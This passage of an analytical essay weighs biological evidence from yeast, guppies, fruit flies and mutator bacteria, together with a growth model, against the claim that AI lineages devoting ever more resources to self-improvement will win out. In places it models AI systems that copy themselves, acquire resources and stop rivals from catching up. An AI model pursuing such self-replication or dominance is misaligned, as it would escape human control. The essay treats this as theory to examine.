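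Alon's group called the charges "baseless". Adler, Tendler and colleagues replied in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* with a test that swaps traits only between species with the same immediate ancestor. If ancestry alone had made the triangle, this shuffling should leave it intact. But the real data fitted a triangle better than the shuffled data in both disputed cases (p = 0.024 for lifespan and mass, p = 0.012 for ammonites). They added that their published studies had checked whether results survived different choices of method, and that Sun and Zhang hadn't shown that the results of any particular study were cherry-picked.

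Another test, by Mikami and Iwasaki, had found no significant front in either data set. Adler and colleagues rejected it because it creates imaginary ammonites with measurements far outside the real range, and triangles 13 times too large on average. That is a serious flaw, but their own test cannot show that selection has optimised the combinations of traits. It swaps traits between sister species, which breaks up any link between mass and lifespan, whatever its cause, so a positive result shows only that the combinations are not random.

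The ammonites are the strongest case for a real front. Shared ancestry doesn't easily explain why the descendants of two surviving genera spread out to the same corners as before, and the match with shell economy and drag is evidence from outside the fossil data. An inherited way of growing shells might have limited every radiation in the same way, but some ammonites and their likely ancestors had open coils that fall outside the triangle. The triangle of whales, shrews and bats has less support of this kind. Biologists are still developing the method. *ParTIpy*, a paper from June 2026, describes software for it. But the method assumes that evolution has brought organisms to the front, so finding a triangle can't by itself confirm that assumption.

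### A front in the laboratory

A more direct approach is to measure what levels of performance evolution can reach. Yeast in a flask of sugar first ferments the sugar to alcohol, then respires the alcohol, and finally sits without food in the stationary phase. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuping Li, Dmitri Petrov and Gavin Sherlock moved yeast populations to fresh food after one, two or five days, so different populations depended on different phases. They collected about 500 improved strains, most with a single helpful mutation, and measured how each performed in every phase.

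Many mutations improved more than one phase, so the original yeast was behind the front, meaning it could still gain at one task without losing at another. But no strain came close to the best scores for both fermentation and respiration, or for both respiration and survival without food. Li and colleagues calculated that if changing a single letter of the yeast's DNA could have combined the best scores in either pair, their experiment would probably have caught it, although their most cautious estimates put the chance of missing it at 12% to 16%.

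This evidence avoids most of the dispute about triangles, because all the strains came from one recent ancestor and the plot's axes show performance, not body measurements. Gifford, in *Life on the frontline reveals constraints*, stresses that the number of strains matters. With only a few, a corner of the plot might be empty just because too few strains were tested. A trade-off can also be missed if a relevant trait isn't measured, since a strain may seem able to improve at two tasks when it could do so only by getting worse at something else.

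### When a compromise wins

Both of the yeast fronts bulged outwards, towards high performance at both tasks. The ecologist Richard Levins had explained in 1962 why that shape matters. He was describing curves in plots of performance at one task against performance at another, whereas Sheftel and colleagues found their curves in plots of traits.

Suppose that a specialist in task 1 scores 10 at that task and 2 at task 2, that a specialist in task 2 has the opposite scores, and that fitness is the average of the two scores. Both specialists have a fitness of 6. If a generalist scores 8 at each task, the front bulges outwards and the generalist is fitter than either specialist. If it scores only 4 at each task, the front sags inwards and both specialists are fitter. A generalist that is equally good at both tasks beats the specialists only if it scores more than 6 at each, which is the average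 of the specialists' scores.

The winner also depends on how much weight each task carries. In the bulging case, the specialist in task 1 beats the compromise once that task carries more than three-quarters of the weight. In the sagging case, the specialist whose task carries more than half the weight wins, and the compromise never does.

Averaging assumes that a high score at one task can make up for a low score at the other, which isn't always true. An animal that finds plenty of food but can't escape predators will soon die. If fitness is the product of the two scores, each specialist has a fitness of 10 × 2 = 20. A compromise that scores 5 at both tasks has a fitness of 25, even though its average is lower (5 versus 6). The more an organism needs to perform every task, the further the front can curve inward before selection favors specialists.

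### Self-improvement as one task among several

If self-improvement is one of an AI system's tasks, alongside earning, copying and defence, a relentless self-improver is the archetype for that task. It sits at one corner of the front and should win only where the environment gives improvement most of the weight. If the front curves smoothly outward, the best design moves towards that corner as the weight on improvement increases, but reaches it only if no other task counts.

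Different points on the Pareto front can win in different environments, just as some customers care most about a model's price and others about its capability. The claim that more self-improvement is always an advantage therefore holds only if all competitive environments weight improvement so heavily that the other tasks hardly matter. The theory doesn't rule this out, but Land and lumpenspace would have to show it.

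A sagging front would help relentless self-improvers more. The front may sag if half a research programme produces much less than half the discoveries, because a system that divides its effort would then do badly at both research and earning. Specialists would win, but those that specialise in earning would beat those that specialise in research wherever earning has more weight.

The relentless self-improver does even worse if fitness depends on copying multiplied by improvement, as the imaginary program did when it spent its whole month on improvement. If a lineage must do some copying to persist, no amount of weight on improvement can make up for doing no copying.

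Land could answer that self-improvement produces better designs for every task, and so shouldn't be counted as one of the tasks. Being good at cracking seeds doesn't make a bird better at catching insects, but a more intelligent system may be better at earning, copying and defence at once.

### Fronts that move

The main limit of the theory is that it takes the available designs as given. A new design can beat old ones at every task, and the whole front then moves outwards.

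In *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast*, Kinsler, Li and colleagues (2024) started new populations from five strains that had improved in a first round of evolution and let them evolve further. Under the same two-day schedule, 85% of the improved strains from the first round had gained in both fermentation and respiration, but only 35% of those from the second round gained in both again. Most of the others became better at respiration and worse at fermentation. A few strains, some with three or four helpful mutations, gained in both and exceeded the limits seen in the first round.

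So the 2019 front was a limit on what one mutation could do. Kinsler and colleagues think the yeast had not yet reached the limits of its metabolism, and was instead held back by how its genes are connected, which allows few single mutations that help with everything. *Toward a Functional Genetics of Adaptation*, a review from July 2026, says it is too early to tell how general this pattern is. If it is common, an early period in which everything improves at once is weak evidence against trade-offs, because a design that starts well behind the front would be expected to improve in the same way. The same caution applies to a new AI model that beats its predecessor at every task on the same budget.

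Moving the front doesn't necessarily change which design wins. If an innovation doubles every score in the bulging example, the specialists go from 6 to 12 and the compromise from 8 to 16, so the compromise still wins. But an innovation that helps some designs more than others can reverse the result. In the sagging example, raising the compromise from 4 to 7 at both tasks would put it ahead of both specialists.

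Land's argument is strongest for a lineage that moves the front through a new discovery. Such a lineage can beat its rivals at every task until they match the discovery, which it could not have done from any position on the old front. But it must divert resources from something else to the search, and the shape of the current front does not indicate how much the next discovery will require.

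## What brains, learning and evolvability cost organisms

Brains and learning come closer than plant growth to what Land and lumpenspace mean by self-improvement, because they let an animal work out better things to do. A bigger plant makes more sugar but is no better at finding new ways to live. Evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation, also comes closer, though it works over generations and not within one life. Biologists have bred fish, flies and bacteria for these traits, or under conditions that require them, and measured the resulting gains and losses.

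### Large brains

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*. It is three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet humans and chimpanzees at rest use about the same energy per kilogram of body weight, so some other part of the human body must use less.

*Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* summarises the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995. They suggested that a change in diet let our ancestors manage with a smaller and less specialised gut, and that the energy this saved went to the brain.

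If brains and guts generally compete for energy, mammals with large brains for their size should have small guts. In 2011, Ana Navarrete and colleagues looked for this pattern in 100 species, 23 of them primates. They compared animals by fat-free weight because fat adds weight but uses little energy. Species with larger brains did not tend to have smaller guts, or less of any other organ that uses a lot of energy, according to *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress*. They did tend to have smaller fat stores. Perhaps animals that can find food in hard times have less need to store it, but a correlation alone can't establish that.

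In fish, by contrast, Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that large-brained cichlids in Lake Tanganyika do have smaller guts and invest more in each of their young.

The mammal result is strong evidence that shrinking the gut is not the usual way to support a large brain, but a large brain still needs extra energy. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* points out that an animal can supply that energy by reducing its gut or by taking in more energy overall. Differences in intake between species could therefore hide the trade-off, as van Noordwijk and de Jong's model predicts.

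Selective breeding avoids much of this problem, since it changes the brains of one species on one diet. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues in Sweden tried it with guppies. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods, then weighed the parents' brains and decided which offspring to breed from. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the scheme, which began with three groups of 75 pairs. From each group, the team founded one line with the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and another with the offspring of the pairs with the smallest. They repeated this selection in each later generation. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the large-brained and small-brained lines differed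 by 9% in relative brain size after two generations.

In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) tested whether large-brained female fish learned to tell numbers apart better than small-brained ones. They put a card with two symbols at one side of each female's tank and a card with four at the other, and left food only beside the number she was supposed to learn. Later they showed her the cards without food and noted which side she swam to first. The large-brained females did better. But the large-brained fish also developed smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* reports that they didn't compensate by eating more or digesting their food better. So selection for larger brains within a single species produced the trade-off between brain and gut that Navarrete's team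 could not find across mammals.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the larger brains had caused the better scores. They suggested that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn, or that large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols to two. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish were fed only during the trials, so all of them must have eaten there. They added that untrained fish from the same lines did not differ in this preference. In a separate test of 24 females, they found no significant difference in how readily large- and small-brained fish ate, though a test that small could miss a modest difference.

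In later experiments, a larger brain seemed to help guppies with some tasks and not others. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* that large-brained males were faster to learn the route through a maze that led to females. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reported that brain size made no difference to how 96 females learned when the rewarded choice kept reversing. By then the lines differed by about 15% in relative brain size and 12% in the number of neurons.

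Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*) tested whether larger brains kept guppies alive. They put large-brained and small-brained guppies together in six artificial streams with pike cichlids, which eat guppies in the wild, and counted the survivors every week for five months. Large-brained females survived 13.5% better than small-brained ones, a figure given in IFLScience's *Big Brained Female Guppies Outsmart Hungry Predators*. Brain size had no noticeable effect on male survival.

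A rough calculation puts the gain and the loss together. If a larger brain raises a female's survival by a fraction s and lowers the number of young she has by a fraction b, it increases her fitness only when

(1 + s)(1 − b) > 1.

With s = 0.135, the larger brain raises her fitness if it reduces her number of young by less than about 12%. In a pool without predators, s may be close to zero, and then the same brain lowers her fitness if it causes even a small loss of young.

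### Faster learning

An animal that learns starts out ignorant and makes mistakes. A bumblebee, for instance, needs practice before it can handle a new kind of flower properly. The ability to learn may also use energy and materials even if the animal never learns anything. Biologists have measured this second disadvantage by breeding animals that learn unusually well.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability at the University of Fribourg. They offered the flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one made bitter with quinine. They then offered both jellies without quinine and raised the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Over the generations, the flies became much better at remembering which flavour to avoid.

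In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that fast-learning fly larvae survived less often than ordinary larvae when competing for scarce food. They mixed the fast learners with larvae of another strain, gave them very little yeast, and counted the survivors. Then they repeated the contest with ordinary larvae in place of the fast learners. About half of the fast learners survived, compared with 80% of the ordinary larvae, according to The New York Times (2008). Learning was no help in this contest, so the larvae had the disadvantages of the ability without its benefits.

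In *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008), the trade-off also appeared in fly populations selected to survive and develop quickly on poor food. They got better at this, but their ability to learn declined, even though the experiment had not selected against learning. Other flies in the same study were selected for better learning but showed no detectable improvement.

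Learning does not always reduce fitness either. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that parasitoid wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as ordinary wasps and produced as many eggs. The only sign of a disadvantage was that their learning ability gradually declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it. However, the wasps lived in comfortable conditions, which can hide a trade-off. The flies' disadvantage, for example, appeared when food was short.

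*The quick are the dead* reviews other experiments in which animals bred for better learning or memory did worse in other ways. Flies bred for better long-term memory died more easily when they dried out. Male worms bred to learn smells were less active and survived less well, but they sired more offspring, so their overall fitness may not have fallen. The paper also reports its own study of pheasants in the wild, in which birds that were slow to unlearn an association lived longer. This correlation could have other causes, but the birds faced real predators and winters.

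### When a fixed response is better

Even if learning took nothing from other activities, an animal might do better without it. *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) describes the usual view that changing environments favour learning and constant ones favour inborn responses. *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of change that have opposite effects on whether learning is favoured.

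Suppose that a fly must choose between two foods, and that one inborn preference is right in a fraction p of generations. Suppose also that what a fly experiences early in life predicts the better food later in life with probability r. A fly that always follows the inborn preference is right with probability p, and one that always follows its experience is right with probability r. If learning reduces success by an amount c in other ways, it is the better strategy only when

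r − c > p.

Selection favours learning when the environment changes between generations but stays stable within a lifetime. In a constant world p is close to 1, so learning can hardly be an advantage. If the better food changes between generations but stays the same during a fly's life, p might be 0.5 and r might be 0.95, and learning is worth a lot. If the better food also changes from hour to hour, r falls to 0.5, so experience is useless and even a small fitness penalty for learning puts learners at a disadvantage.

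Dunlap and Stephens exposed populations of fruit flies to different patterns of environmental change over many generations. Some patterns favoured learning and others selected against it. In related work, they made either colour or smell a reliable sign of a bitter taste for dozens of generations. *Origins of Knowledge* explains that the reliability of these associations shaped what the flies' descendants could learn.

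By writing of "fitness across niches", lumpenspace in effect assumes that r stays high for an intelligent agent in every niche. A more intelligent agent may well be able to raise r by finding better evidence, which fruit flies can do only a little. But no amount of intelligence helps if the available evidence doesn't predict what will happen next. And the flies evolved to learn the particular associations that had been reliable, which is narrower than a general increase in intelligence.

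### Twelve populations of bacteria

A lineage of bacteria can become better at evolving. The best-known experiment on the subject began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain, each in its own flask with a small amount of glucose as food. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population to fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations before the glucose runs out. The team also freezes samples at intervals, so it can revive old bacteria and make them compete against their descendants.

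*Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) examines bacterial populations that had been evolving for more than 73,000 generations. Conditions in the experiment stay the same from day to day, and nobody chooses which bacteria reproduce. The bacteria never exchange genes, so each cell inherits all its DNA from one parent.

Paul Sniegowski, Philip Gerrish and Lenski reported in 1997 that three of the twelve populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than their ancestor's. Such bacteria are called mutators, or hypermutators. Sniegowski (2017) dates their appearance to about generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. By generation 50,000, six populations had become mutators, according to the *Changing Mutation Rates* page on the LTEE website.

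A mutator usually arises when a mutation breaks one of the genes that repair DNA. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so a mutator has more defective offspring than a normal cell, but its descendants are also more likely to include one that is fitter than any cell already in the flask. Mutation rate is therefore a fairly close counterpart of the improvement share, because a higher rate means losing some offspring now for a better chance of improvement later.

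A mutator's total immediate disadvantage is about 1%, according to the LTEE's account. The ancestral strain has about five million letters of DNA and miscopies each with a probability of about one in ten billion per generation, which gives about 0.0005 mutations per cell per generation. A hundredfold increase raises this to 0.05, so about 95% of a mutator's offspring still have no new mutation, and many of the mutations that do occur are harmless.

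### How mutators spread

A 1% disadvantage eliminates most mutators, but new ones keep appearing. If they arise at a rate u per generation and selection removes them at a rate c, their share of the population settles at about u/c. With u between one in a million and one in 100,000, and c = 0.01, mutators make up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the population.

They can then spread by hitchhiking. If a mutator cell happens to acquire a very useful mutation, its descendants take over the flask, and because bacteria in this experiment never exchange genes, all of them also inherit the broken repair gene. Suppose mutators make up a share q of the population, and each is m times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next mutation that takes over. The probability that the next winner is a mutator is

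mq / (mq + 1 − q).

With m = 100 and q = 0.05%, this is about 5%. A normal cell will probably win the first takeover and the second, but after fourteen takeovers, the chance that a mutator has won at least one is slightly better than even. If mutators reach 1% of the population, they have a 50% chance of producing the next winner, and at half the population, a 99% chance. They are then very hard to displace as long as large improvements remain to be found.

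Maddamsetti and Grant think the high mutation rate probably spread because it was linked to highly beneficial mutations, not because it was beneficial in itself. This is quite close to what Land describes. A type that changes itself more often takes over the population, although most of its changes are useless or harmful.

But according to *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria*, hitchhiking requires that mutations with large benefits be available and that the bacteria not take up genes from one another. If they do, a normal cell can acquire the useful mutation without the broken repair gene, and the mutator loses the advantage of having produced it. This form of selection would also be weak among the small programs that the LessWrong reader imagined taking useful mechanisms from one another.

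### Why mutation rates fell again

High mutation rates did not last in every population. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (Wielgoss et al., 2013) describes a population in which a broken gene, *mutT*, had raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Two lineages later acquired separate mutations in another gene, *mutY*, that cut the rate by 40% to 60%, and both lineages spread.

By then the bacteria had already acquired most of the large improvements available, and their adaptation had slowed. Mutators therefore gained less from their extra mutations but still produced as many defective offspring as before. Halving the mutation rate reduced the resulting disadvantage from about 1% to about 0.5%, a small gain that could now compete with the gains from other new mutations.

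The LTEE's account offers a possible explanation for why selection didn't take the mutation rate straight back to its original level. A lineage that halves a hundredfold mutation rate avoids half of the loss but still produces useful mutations about 50 times as often as the ancestor did. Returning to the ancestral rate would avoid only another 0.5% and give up nearly all of that advantage. The best mutation rate was therefore below the hundredfold rate but still well above the ancestral one.

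Maddamsetti and Grant found that the rate of new point mutations, which change a single letter of DNA, fell clearly in three of the six hypermutator populations. One of these three returned to roughly the ancestral rate when a repeated stretch of DNA in a repair gene regained its original length. The change was subtle in a fourth population, the one Wielgoss and colleagues had studied, and the remaining two showed no such decline.

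The same thing can happen much faster under harsher conditions. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that *E. coli* exposed to rising levels of ethanol evolved high mutation rates, which fell quickly during periods when the ethanol level stayed constant. Other mutations had apparently compensated for the broken repair genes, which had not been fixed.

Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, engineered *E. coli* strains with four different mutation rates, up to 100 times the normal one, and let them evolve for 3,000 generations. Populations with modestly higher rates adapted faster than those with the normal rate and also grew better than their ancestors in some unfamiliar environments. At the highest rate, some populations adapted less well than those with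 the normal rate and did badly in all of about 90 other environments. Their mutation rates also fell sharply.

This is the most direct biological test of whether more self-improvement, at least of this crude kind, is always an advantage. Some extra mutation helped, but much more did harm. A defender of Land could say that random mutation is a poor model of intelligent redesign, which would discard most bad changes before making them. That is a good reason to expect the best improvement share to be higher for intelligent agents, but not to expect it to be one, because testing and discarding designs also takes resources.

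### Mutators in the gut

An animal's gut is closer than a flask to the conditions in which *E. coli* normally lives. In 2001, Antoine Giraud and colleagues reported an experiment in which they gave germ-free mice a mixture of normal and mutator *E. coli*. The mutators increased at first because they adapted to the gut sooner. *The First Steps of Adaptation of Escherichia coli to the Gut* explains that they hitchhiked with the useful mutations they produced. The advantage disappeared once the bacteria had adapted.

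The mutators had meanwhile accumulated mutations that were harmless in the gut but often harmful elsewhere. When they had to colonize new mice, they competed less well than before. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* found similar damage in laboratory bacteria, which lost the ability to use foods they no longer encountered, and called a high mutation rate "an ill-fated long-term strategy" even for large populations. In these cases, the lineages that changed fastest ended up able to live in fewer environments.

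Other mouse studies show that this does not always hold. *The First Steps of Adaptation* looked for new mutators among *E. coli* that were adapting rapidly to the gut, and found none. *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* (Ramiro, Durão and colleagues, 2020) did find mutators, with mutation rates about 1,000 times normal. They persisted for more than 1,000 generations alongside lineages with much lower rates. Some lineages accumulated only 4 mutations and others more than 600, but most harmful mutations seem to have reduced fitness by no more than about 0.01% each. A second mutation in the same DNA-copying machinery also helped to keep the mutators fit. A very high mutation rate can therefore persist where harmful mutations do little damage, though here it did not drive out lineages with lower rates.

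### Selecting lineages for evolvability

In all these experiments, evolvability spread, if at all, as a by-product of competition between individual cells. In 2025, Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey reported an experiment in *Science* in which whole lineages survived or died out depending on their ability to evolve. Their experiment is the best biological evidence that competition can favour self-improvement.

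In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey studied the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can live as either of two types in an unshaken tube of broth. One type makes cellulose and forms a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. The other makes no cellulose and lives among the mat-formers. Each type creates conditions that favour mutants of the other. The mat gives the second type somewhere to live, and the second type uses up the oxygen below the surface.

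Barnett and colleagues ran four metapopulations, each a group of eight lineages. Each lineage began with a mat-forming cell. After six days, they spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of the type that does not form mats. If they found one, they used it to start a fresh tube, and three days later they looked for mat-formers again. Because each tube began from a single colony of one type, the lineage had to produce the other type by mutation each time. If it did not, they declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

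In two groups, the lineages that took over had broken repair genes and overall mutation rates 300 and 350 times higher than normal. In a third, every lineage died out at the 48th switch. In the fourth, the winning lineage kept a normal overall mutation rate, but one short stretch of DNA in a gene that controls cellulose became about 10,000 times more likely to mutate.

The mechanism is a sequence of seven DNA letters that the cell's copying machinery sometimes duplicates by slipping. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy shifts the reading of everything after it and disables the gene, and the cell starts to make cellulose. If a later slip removes the extra copy, or adds two more to make 21 extra letters, the gene works again and cellulose production stops. The more copies there are, the more often the machinery slips. The lineage could now switch back and forth without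 damaging the rest of its DNA.

This switch took a long time to evolve. Over 80 rounds, Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in 84 genes, and many lineages reached dead ends because they had broken something they couldn't repair. The crucial gene had accumulated 24 mutations before the winning lineage spread. Several of them made up for earlier damage by increasing the gene's activity, until it was 30 times as active as in the ancestor. This greater activity also made the sequence more likely to slip. Each of these mutations was immediately useful because it gave the cells the form they needed in that round. Once lineages began to use the repeated sequence, the proportion dying at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

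Even then, selection did not keep raising the mutation rate. Lineages that gained several copies of the sequence periodically went back to one, probably because the tubes held so many bacteria that a lower rate usually produced the right mutant in time. Barnett and colleagues then made the task harder by cutting the populations to a thirtieth of their size and allowing only 24 hours for each switch. They started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy. Every lineage that made the first switch by losing its extra copy died at the next one. The lineages that survived to the end averaged eight extra copies, and some had sixteen. The best degree of evolvability depended on how quickly the environment changed and how severe the consequences of failing to adapt were.

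The switch also had a benefit that nobody had selected for. When a lineage switched to the non-cellulose type through the repeated sequence, it picked up at least one additional mutation 21% of the time, compared with 6% when it switched another way. Barnett and colleagues suggest that lineages that switched early had more time left in the tube to adapt in other ways. Of the extra mutations they tested, two in one lineage together raised the fitness of the mat-forming type by about 40%, but several others had no measurable effect. Land relies on a similar feedback, in which solving one problem quickly leaves more time to solve others.

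The result required unusual conditions. The same two challenges had to keep coming back, so that past success predicted future success. A lineage that failed once had to die out completely, and a successful one had to replace it. Without these replacements, all four groups would have died out early. The lineages also had to stay separate long enough for differences in evolvability to show. Finally, the steps towards the switch had to be immediately useful to the cells, because selection within each tube would otherwise have removed them.

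Barnett and colleagues call their procedure "contrived" and think such strict conditions are rare in nature. They expect something similar in disease-causing bacteria, which must keep changing their surfaces to escape the immune system and often pass through very small populations when they infect a new host. Many of these bacteria do have mutation-prone repeats in the relevant genes.

lumpenspace's defence of intelligence as a goal depends on events that nobody foresaw, and the winning lineage had evolved to meet two that it had encountered dozens of times. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a bacterium with many such switches could combine them in new ways and so cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Their experiment did not test this. The general mutators in the other two successful groups might be better prepared for a real surprise, but they would also accumulate harmful mutations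 throughout their DNA while they waited for it.

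## Diminishing returns to improvement

The mutators in Lenski's flasks lost part of their advantage once the bacteria had found most of the large improvements. The same could happen to a self-improving AI lineage. How much a lineage should put into self-improvement depends on how much the next gain will add and how much work it will take to find, and both can change as the lineage gets better. Land assumes that each gain makes the next one easier, but in Lenski's bacteria, later gains have been much smaller than early ones.

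### Slower gains without a visible ceiling

In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski used contests between revived ancestors and their descendants to trace the fitness of the twelve populations over 50,000 generations. By the end, the descendants grew on average about 1.7 times as fast as the ancestors, a relative fitness of 1.7, and most of the rise came early.

They compared two curves, each with its own constants a and b, where t is the number of generations:

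w = 1 + at/(t + b) (a hyperbola)

w = (1 + bt)^a (a power law)

The hyperbola and the power law both flatten with time, but only the hyperbola approaches a ceiling. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that both fit the data well, but the power law fit much better. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, the power law also predicted later fitness accurately when Wiser and colleagues fitted it only to the early generations. Lenski's group then ran more than 1,100 new contests to cover another 10,000 generations, and the power law again fit better than the hyperbola.

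In the fitted power law, a is about 0.095 and b is about 0.005. Fitness therefore rises by more than a third in the first 5,000 generations, but by only about 1% between generations 45,000 and 50,000. Wiser and colleagues extrapolated the curve to 2.5 billion generations and got a fitness of about 4.7. No bacterium can divide infinitely fast, so fitness must eventually stop following the curve, but 50,000 generations in an unchanging environment gave no indication of when it will.

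### Why the next mutation helps less

Part of the slowdown comes from epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on the other genes in the cell. In 2011, Aisha Khan and colleagues took the first five mutations to spread through one of Lenski's populations and built bacteria with all 32 combinations. The mutations generally gave a smaller advantage in strains that were already fitter, although one tended to give a larger one.

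Hsin-Hung Chou and colleagues published a similar experiment in the same year and could partly explain the result. Their bacterium depended on a foreign metabolic pathway they had introduced, and this pathway deformed the cells. Three of the four mutations they studied helped less in fitter strains, and all three worked by reducing the deformity. Once one mutation had repaired much of the damage, the others had less to repair. The gains from two ways of speeding up the same slow step in a program overlap similarly.

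Diminishing returns are common but not universal. *Epistasis and evolution* describes them in bacteria, yeast and viruses, and adds that among closely related strains, those that start out least fit usually adapt fastest. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* cites some pairs of helpful mutations that do more together than their separate effects would suggest.

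Harmful mutations often do more damage in fitter strains, so diminishing returns can't be due only to having fewer things left to repair. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* attributes both effects to widespread interactions among genes. A very fit strain owes much of its fitness to combinations of genes that work well together, and almost any new mutation disturbs some of them. If large software systems are like this, a heavily tuned system will be harder to improve than a crude one, even when many better designs exist.

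Wiser and colleagues built epistasis into a model of the flasks. *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success* gives the formula. If the helpful mutations available to the ancestor have an average advantage of 1/α, then after a mutation with advantage s has spread, the average for the next one is

1 / [α(1 + gs)],

where g sets how strongly returns diminish. If g is 6, a mutation worth 10% cuts the average benefit of the next by more than a third. The model also includes clonal interference, which arises because these bacteria don't exchange genes. Two useful mutations in different cells can't combine, so one lineage displaces the other and its mutation is lost. Together, the two processes produce a power law.

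### How returns set the best share

The following model is an illustration built for this argument, not a result from the literature. A lineage has n copies and a capability of k, and spends a constant share x of its resources on improvement:

dn/dt = (1 − x)kn

dk/dt = r x k^(1−β)

Here k is how fast the lineage would multiply if it did nothing but copy itself, and r is a constant for the speed of research. The number β measures how quickly returns diminish. If β is 1, each doubling of capability takes twice as long as the one before. If β is 3, it takes eight times as long, and if β is 0.2, only 15% longer.

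For any β above zero, the second equation makes k^β grow at a steady rate of βrx. After a long time the starting capability hardly matters, and k is close to (βrxt)^(1/β). The copies multiply at a rate of (1 − x)k, so in the long run the lineage that grows fastest is the one with the largest value of

(1 − x) x^(1/β).

Raising x slightly increases x^(1/β) at a proportional rate of 1/(βx) and reduces 1 − x at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − x). The two balance when 1 − x = βx, which gives the best share:

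x* = 1/(1 + β).

| β | Best share (x*) | Growth at x = 0.9 while the best lineage grows a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | about 195,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 67% | about 1,900-fold |
| 1 | 50% | about 145-fold |
| 3 | 25% | about 17-fold |
| 10 | 9% | about 7-fold |

A lineage that spends 90% on improvement does nearly as well as any other if β is 0.2, but falls far behind if β is 1 or more. It is always more capable than the winner. It loses because it uses so little of that capability to make copies.

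The power law for *E. coli* corresponds to a β of 1/a, or about 10.5, which makes the best share about 9%. Bacteria don't allocate resources to research, so this isn't a prediction about them. But even when a trait keeps improving with no apparent limit, the best share of a lineage's resources to devote to it can be small.

A lineage that knew when the contest would end could do better by changing the share it spends on improvement over time. Like Cohen's plant, it should put everything into improvement first and then everything into copies, switching after a fraction 1/(1 + β) of the time. Over the whole contest, it would spend the same fraction on improvement as it would with the best constant share.

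### When research improves the researcher

An AI system that improves itself also becomes a better researcher, which is the feedback that Land emphasises. The model's β already accounts for this feedback. Suppose β would be 1.2 if researchers' ability were fixed, because each gain is harder to find than the last. If research speed instead rises in proportion to capability, the net β is 0.2, and the best share rises from 45% to 83%.

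With enough help, β reaches zero and capability grows exponentially. The formula then gives a best share of 1, but only as a limit. Over a contest of length T, the best constant share satisfies

x(1 − x) = 1/(rT)

approximately, once rT is large. It is about 89% when rT is 10 and 99% when rT is 100. The lineage should always keep something for copying, but the longer the contest, the less it should keep.

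Below zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Taken literally, the equation implies that capability becomes infinite at a finite date, and a higher improvement share makes that date earlier. The claim that more self-improvement is always an advantage is strongest here, because a rival that puts even a little more into improvement can reach any given level sooner and then pull further ahead.

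Capability can't become infinite, so β must rise again at some point. A program can't sort a list in fewer than zero steps, and a computer of a given size can do only a limited amount of computation. If capability has a hard ceiling, the best share of resources to spend on improvement drops to zero once the lineage reaches it, apart from whatever the lineage needs for upkeep or, in a changing contest, to match its rivals' progress. An agent that kept spending 90% on improvement after that would multiply at a tenth of the rate of an equally capable agent that had stopped.

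A long stretch of negative β could still determine the outcome of the competition if the first lineage through it could stop the others from following. But that lineage would need to put heavy effort into improving itself only during that stretch.

### Estimates from human research

Most evidence about β comes from human research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared how fast various technologies had improved with how many researchers worked on them. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. They estimated β at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole American economy.

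Chips have a low β despite the 18-fold increase because transistor numbers doubled about 20 times over the same period. Each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. The economy's productivity has doubled far fewer times, so a similar loss of research productivity implies that returns diminish much faster.

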